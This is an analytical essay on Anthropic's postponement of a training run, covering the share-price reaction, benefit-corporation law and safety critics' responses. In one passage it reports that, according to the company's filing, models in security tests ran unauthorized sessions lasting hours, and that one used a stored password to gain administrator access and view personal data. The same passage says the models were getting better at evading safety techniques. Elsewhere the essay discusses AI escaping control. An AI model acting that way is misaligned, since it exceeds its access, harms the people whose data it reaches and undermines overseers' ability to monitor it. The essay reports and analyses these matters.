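Anthropic's 16% rise on November 30 was not clearly outside the share's normal range, though a move that size would be extraordinary for most companies this large. After its first day of trading, the share had only five daily returns before November 30, including a fall of 6.5% and a gain of more than 10%. Those two moves alone mean that the standard deviation of the five returns was at least 5.8%, whatever the other three were. The rise on November 30 was therefore at most about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and with only five days for comparison, the usual statistical test requires about three.

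If Anthropic extends the delay in the middle of January, economists could measure the reaction more reliably because they would have a longer price history, of nearly 40 days of trading. They would still need the announcement to fall on a day without other major news about the company.

Other news about Anthropic was also circulating on November 30. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the AI industry that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic had not confirmed them when Nolan wrote on Monday morning, and some experts thought they were overblown. Reuters then reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in cryptography designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. By early on December 1, Anthropic had published a paper on the method. It can undo a type of encryption based on mathematical problems that experts had thought even quantum computers couldn't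 solve, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

The cryptography news could have moved Anthropic's shares in either direction. It suggested that Anthropic's models could do very valuable research, but it might also have led to lawsuits or new government restrictions. Investors seem to have taken it seriously, because cybersecurity shares surged on November 30. Cloudflare rose 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. 정 connects those gains to the Reuters report, and Anthropic's delay is unlikely to have caused them. If the cryptography news could move these companies' shares that much, it could easily have moved Anthropic's too.

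Only a third of the day's gain had come by the first trade, although the essay was already out. The rest may have been a response to later news, or investors may have taken a few hours to read a long essay.

Even if the essay caused the whole rise, investors might not have been reacting to the delay. Amodei also described other security work in it and proposed a federal law. Some investors may have expected the law to hold back Anthropic's rivals, or to burden smaller companies more than large ones.

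The later gains may also have had other causes. Nasdaq had announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21. Funds that copy the index will have to buy the shares, so other investors have a reason to buy first. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that this could push the price up further. On December 3, investors also learned that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That could have eased fears of a government crackdown on Anthropic's research.

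### Why might investors have liked or disliked the delay?

Some headlines presented the rise as a response to the postponement, including Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026). But the coverage contains little testimony from investors. 정 reports a view in the market that the safety measures had made Anthropic more trustworthy, and adds that bargain hunters probably bought after the shares fell below the offer price. 中财网's *Anthropic延迟AI模型训练 安全优先ANT股仍看好* (2026), from a Chinese investment site, warns that a delay could postpone revenue and give rivals more time to win business customers, but observes that investors didn't seem very worried. Neither article names anyone who bought or sold because of the delay.

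The delay is unlikely to explain most of the rise, given the amounts of money involved. By 정's figures, Anthropic gained $190 billion in market value in one day and ended it worth $1.42 trillion. At the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to 中财网, or about $9 billion every six weeks. If the delay had wiped out six weeks of revenue, the direct loss would have been less than 1% of the company's market value. The loss could be much larger if customers moved to a rival permanently, which is possible when the leading developers are only a few months apart.

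Lower computing costs would justify an even smaller gain. If the delay permanently saved $1 billion, that would be about half a percent of $190 billion. Anthropic probably saves much less, because it still plans to do the training run and the delay doesn't cancel its contracts for about $900 billion of infrastructure.

A lower risk of disaster could be worth far more to shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in the company's share filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders would bear much of the uninsured loss, so they have a financial reason to want better security.

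But this explanation also requires an extreme belief. Suppose that a disaster would make the shares worthless, and that investors bought on November 30 only because the delay made one less likely. To justify a 15.9% rise, they would have had to believe that the chance of disaster had been about 14% and that the delay eliminated it. Six weeks of extra security and alignment work could reasonably be worth something to shareholders, but hardly a 15.9% increase in the share price.

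Investors may also have stayed calm because Anthropic could afford to wait. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It didn't need the next model's revenue to pay its bills in the spring.

Analysts expected the share price to reach about $153 on average, according to 中财网. That forecast doesn't reveal much about the delay, because it is based on the company's growth and the hope that businesses will build Claude into their daily work. The December 1 average also probably came from only a few analysts, because banks that sell a new share customarily wait 25 days before publishing research on it.

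### What had Anthropic told investors?

Investors already knew that Anthropic might delay a model for security. The company had disclosed the delay of more than a month described in its November prospectus in its October 26 filing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

The October date makes it less likely that this was the delay Amodei described in his essay. The run he moved to January had been due in November, so it wasn't late yet when Anthropic filed. The spokesperson who mentioned a security delay to Axios also called the model "recent", which sounds more like a model that already existed. But Anthropic gave no dates in the filing and could have been describing a postponement it had already decided on.

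The price on November 27 probably already reflected some of the cost of such delays, whether there had been one or two. If there were two, investors had seen Anthropic hold back a model before, so the second delay surprised them less. If there was only one, they had known about it for five weeks, and the main new information in Amodei's essay was the January date.

Anthropic also warned investors that security interruptions could delay revenue and weaken its competitive position, and that safety measures could slow its progress compared with other developers. It described the break-ins during security tests, which involved four models and unauthorized sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model used a stored password to gain administrator privileges and look at someone's personal data. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques,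 so its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

Investors had less warning that Anthropic might slow down as a general policy. Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic's central business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepted that plan should have worried more about the proposed 60- to 90-day wait, which would affect every generation of models, than about one late training run.

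### What may a public benefit corporation do?

Anthropic's directors must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders', so they have room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic warned that these duties could conflict with its financial performance and reduce the value of its shares.

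The directors of an ordinary company could probably have approved the same delay. American courts usually let directors give up some profit now for a plausible benefit later, and protecting an expensive product from thieves is a normal business reason. Anthropic's special status matters more for a delay that helps the public but has no expected return for shareholders, such as a six-month pause to study alignment.

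The status doesn't require Anthropic to delay the run. Its directors could have weighed the same interests and started it in November, for example because they thought Claude's benefits to customers outweighed the extra risk.

A shareholder could sue over the decision but would have little chance of winning. Under Delaware law, investors in a listed benefit corporation can challenge how its directors balance these interests if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the November 30 price, about 19,000 shares would be enough. But the law protects a decision by informed directors with no personal conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. It would also be hard to show that the announcement caused a loss, because the shares rose by 15.9% just after it.

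## How did AI safety researchers and campaigners judge the delay?

By November 2026, Anthropic had lost the trust of many AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once supported it. Early responses to the delay ranged from approval of a costly step to disbelief that the company was offering so little. Much of the harshest criticism of Anthropic predates November 30 and so can't be a response to the delay, but it helps explain why some people doubted the company's motives.

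### The break with old allies

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and most of their early employees came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent figures in that community now see Anthropic as a threat.

The dispute reached a much larger public when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. He wrote that the people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling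 for a slowdown.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the broadest attack on Anthropic. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

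The signatories' complaint that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges presumably refers to its general promise to pause, which it did drop. But Anthropic announced the new policy publicly in February, so "quietly" seems inaccurate.

The signatories want different things. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, have long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Guillaume Verdon also signed. Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, is a leading figure in effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Other signatories include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Geoffrey Irving, whose plan for limited pauses resembles Anthropic's delay in some ways. The statement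 is good evidence that people distrust Anthropic for many reasons, but little evidence of how they would judge a six-week delay.

On the day of the listing, Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to the crowd. Police arrested four demonstrators, including Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). There was also a protest in New York (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026).

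Soares published his own criticism that day, eleven days before the delay became public, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. He thinks Amodei falls short partly by not being frank enough in public. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's concerns were mainly about Anthropic.

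Amodei could answer that he is trying to change the circumstances, since he uses the November essay to ask for a law that would slow every frontier company. This is a reasonable reply to the main charge, but it does less to answer the complaint about frankness, because he still hasn't said what evidence would make Anthropic stop. In the essay, which Ortutay quotes, he writes only that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

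Two days before the announcement, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could believe this without thinking Anthropic is the least careful developer, if they also think it is the most likely to be first to build AI that could escape control. For example, if Anthropic had a 50% chance of being first and a 20% chance of then losing control, it would contribute ten percentage points of risk. A rival with a 20% chance of being first and a 40% chance of then losing control would contribute eight. Someone who reasons this way could welcome or fear Anthropic losing its lead, depending on who would take over.

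### Those who welcomed it

Some of the first reactions to the delay appeared under StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the most popular comment, RogerDearnaley stresses that the delay is only one of several sacrifices Anthropic is making. He points to the researchers it is moving from capabilities to safety, and to its work on protecting the weights, which he thinks was overdue. He considers it rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, given Amodei's beliefs about the odds.

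Nolan puts Anthropic's headcount at more than 5,000, so if about 150 people are transferring, they make up at most 3% of the staff. They probably make up a much larger share of the people who can design and run a frontier training run, so the 3% figure understates what Anthropic is giving up.

Jacob Young, another commenter, thinks the statement is worth celebrating because the head of the leading AI company has stated his concerns openly. Young also expects that if Anthropic used the delay as cover to race ahead, someone inside would expose it. That seems plausible, because Coxon's post showed that an employee with a serious complaint can reach an enormous audience, and several teams would have to know that a supposedly delayed run was under way. Insiders would find it harder to expose a delay that was real but would have happened anyway, because few people may know why a schedule changed.

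A commenter called Afterimage makes a related argument from Amodei's incentives, that a mostly fake pause would throw away Anthropic's remaining trust for a very minor gain. Afterimage would therefore expect one only if superintelligence were a few months away. This is reassuring about the present delay, but it also implies that outsiders should trust such promises least when superintelligence is close, which is when the promises matter most.

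These few comments were written within hours of the announcement, mostly by people whose expertise is unclear, so they can't show what safety researchers in general think. Archimedes' question about whether the delay was "safety-washing", or safety measures for show, had 28 points, almost as many as RogerDearnaley's defence, which had 31.

### Those who thought it far too small

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reacted to the delay with near despair. After Amodei's September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei, he wrote, was proposing to slow to about 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that 50 was too generous and that he should have said 85.

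He bases this mainly on Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help with research on more capable ones. He assumes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control. If all progress halts during each wait, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this optimistic, because there may be fewer than six generations left.

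Häggström's figure of 84 days is also optimistic because the older models keep working during each wait. If every new model doubled the speed of research, six waits would gain only 42 days. But Häggström doesn't count the pretraining delay, and adding those six weeks to his figure gives 126 days, or about four months. That is still well short of the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei wanted in September.

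The waiting period Amodei wants in law looks much better by the same arithmetic. On Häggström's assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei asked for. So Häggström's calculation is a strong argument against relying on the voluntary measure but a weaker one against the whole plan.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to as well. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. He therefore supports the "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" position, and counts Mowshowitz and Buterin on the same side.

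Amodei's best reply is that a long pause by one company may only change which company leads. Any further effect would depend on how rivals and governments reacted. Nobody has good evidence on that because no frontier company has ever paused for long enough, and a six-week delay is probably too short to provide much evidence.

### Mowshowitz's analysis

Mowshowitz, whose long commentaries are widely read in AI safety, published his response on December 2. He agrees with Amodei about much of the proposed law. He strongly supports keeping states free to regulate frontier models and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause. He considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, because the companies' incentives don't match what safety requires.

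He also accepts Amodei's answer to the objection that China will overtake the US if the US is cautious. He supports the three chip bills Amodei backs, though he hasn't studied their full text.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei about how much risk good management can remove. Amodei says the risk from building AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz grants that developers' mistakes can make the risk much worse, but complains that Amodei gives no argument that the right choices can make it very small.

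Suppose the chance of losing control of advanced AI is 20%, and 18 of those 20 percentage points come from carelessness, such as badly designed training tasks and weak monitoring. A developer who does everything well would then face a risk of 2%. If only five points come from carelessness and the other 15 come from problems that nobody knows how to solve, the same developer would still face a risk of 15%. Anthropic's work during the delay would help a great deal in the first case, but most of the danger would remain in the second, however well the staff did the work.

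Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe in something like the first case, because only that belief can justify the Race to the Top. Anthropic pushes other companies to build superintelligence sooner by competing for the lead, and to adopt better practices by setting an example. If those practices were good enough to make AI safe, faster development might be acceptable. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the race speeds up development without making it safe enough.

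Mowshowitz's objection is hard to answer by pointing to any single measure, including this delay. Amodei can reply that the standard keeps rising, since in September he committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders watch, and by the end of November the company was delaying a training run. This is real progress in under three months. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were also improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the standard could rise and still fall further behind what the models require.

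Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Does Anthropic's record make the delay more believable?

Amodei had given his fullest defence of that record in October. Anthropic was facing a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill, and Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that the company's response still didn't address the central issue. Two days later, Amodei replied on X by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, as Constantin reports.

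Amodei's most important example was Mythos. Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't offer them to ordinary customers until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners who protect computer systems from attack. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Some outside evidence supports the value of that wait. By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, defenders had roughly eight months between Anthropic's first Mythos-class model and a Chinese near-equal. For the first four, Anthropic gave them a head start over the general public. An immediate general release would have given criminals the same abilities in February.

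But the pretraining delay is a more convincing sign of restraint than the decision to hold back Mythos, even though it is shorter. Anthropic lost sales while it kept the finished Mythos model from customers, though it could still develop successors. The delay slows its work at the frontier, which many of its critics care about more than its revenue.

Amodei also listed Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control, its strict biological safeguards, and its part in California's AI safety law, SB 53. He said rivals sometimes use the strictness of the biological safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic, which is decent evidence that the company loses business over them. Refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies also costs revenue, but it fits Amodei's aim of keeping China behind and does not reduce the risk of Anthropic losing control of its own models.

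SB 53 is the most relevant to Calvin's subject, since a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to support a safety law. But a company can support one useful law and seek self-serving terms in the next, so the other eight decisions don't settle a dispute about lobbying. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

### Publicity, or an attempt to shape the rules?

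The suspicion that Anthropic uses safety as marketing predates the delay. On September 15, Rod Trent, a technology blogger, called existential risk the company's marketing department. He described Amodei's word "frontier" as "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that it protects the leading companies from competitors. Trent also stressed that Amodei wasn't proposing to pause training. That criticism needs revising because Anthropic postponed a training run eleven weeks later.

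Also in September, David Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He compared outside monitoring by METR to the work of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argued that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties, which METR can't.

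The comparison is partly unfair to METR, because Enron paid Arthur Andersen very well, whereas METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic and published findings that embarrassed the company. But Karpf is right about penalties, because if METR found that Anthropic had started the delayed run early, it could only report this, and Anthropic could continue the run.

Karpf wants governments to hold AI companies liable when their products break into websites, and to enforce this strictly enough that the companies slow down to avoid ruin. Amodei's November proposals include part of this, as they would preserve liability and let the authorities block unsafe models. Karpf also warned that the regulations Anthropic supports all happen to give it an advantage. The new proposals could too, because a company that already has embedded evaluators and a large safety staff would find them easier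 to follow than a smaller competitor would.

A careful company would gain from almost any rule that requires care, so that advantage doesn't prove bad faith. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. A better test is whether he supports rules that would hurt Anthropic. Of his proposals, the 60- to 90-day wait is the hardest to explain as self-interest, because it would probably set Anthropic back more than companies whose new models speed up their research less.

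After the announcement, the LessWrong commenter Heather A. Cam worried that the delay might be a "fake out", because it would end around the time the new Congress takes its seats. Other readers mostly disagreed. The timing would suit a company that wanted to look responsible while lawmakers were deciding what to do, but Anthropic could have announced the same delay before its share offering, when good publicity would have helped it most. If the delay in its October 26 filing is the same one, the company decided on it at least three weeks before the MisAnthropic Statement and the protest, so it can't have been a response to either. Amodei may still have written about it at length because of them.

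### Those who don't want AI to slow down

Accelerationists such as Verdon attacked Anthropic before the delay, and signing the statement doesn't commit them to any view of the delay. They could agree with the statement's objections to self-serving regulation and concentrated power without sharing its authors' fear of extinction. A voluntary delay should bother them less than a law would, because it leaves other companies free to continue.

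Amodei himself supplies the best argument for their side. He wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if a six-week delay postponed a complete cure by six weeks, about 1.15 million more people would die. If it postponed the cure by only two or three days, the range Lifland gives for the delay to dangerous capabilities, between 55,000 and 82,000 more would die.

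With about 8.2 billion people alive, even a delay that led to 1.15 million deaths, the larger number, would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 7,000. If that chance is at least 10%, as Hubinger estimates, the six weeks would need to remove only about one seven-hundredth of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible would see almost no benefit to weigh against the lost lives.
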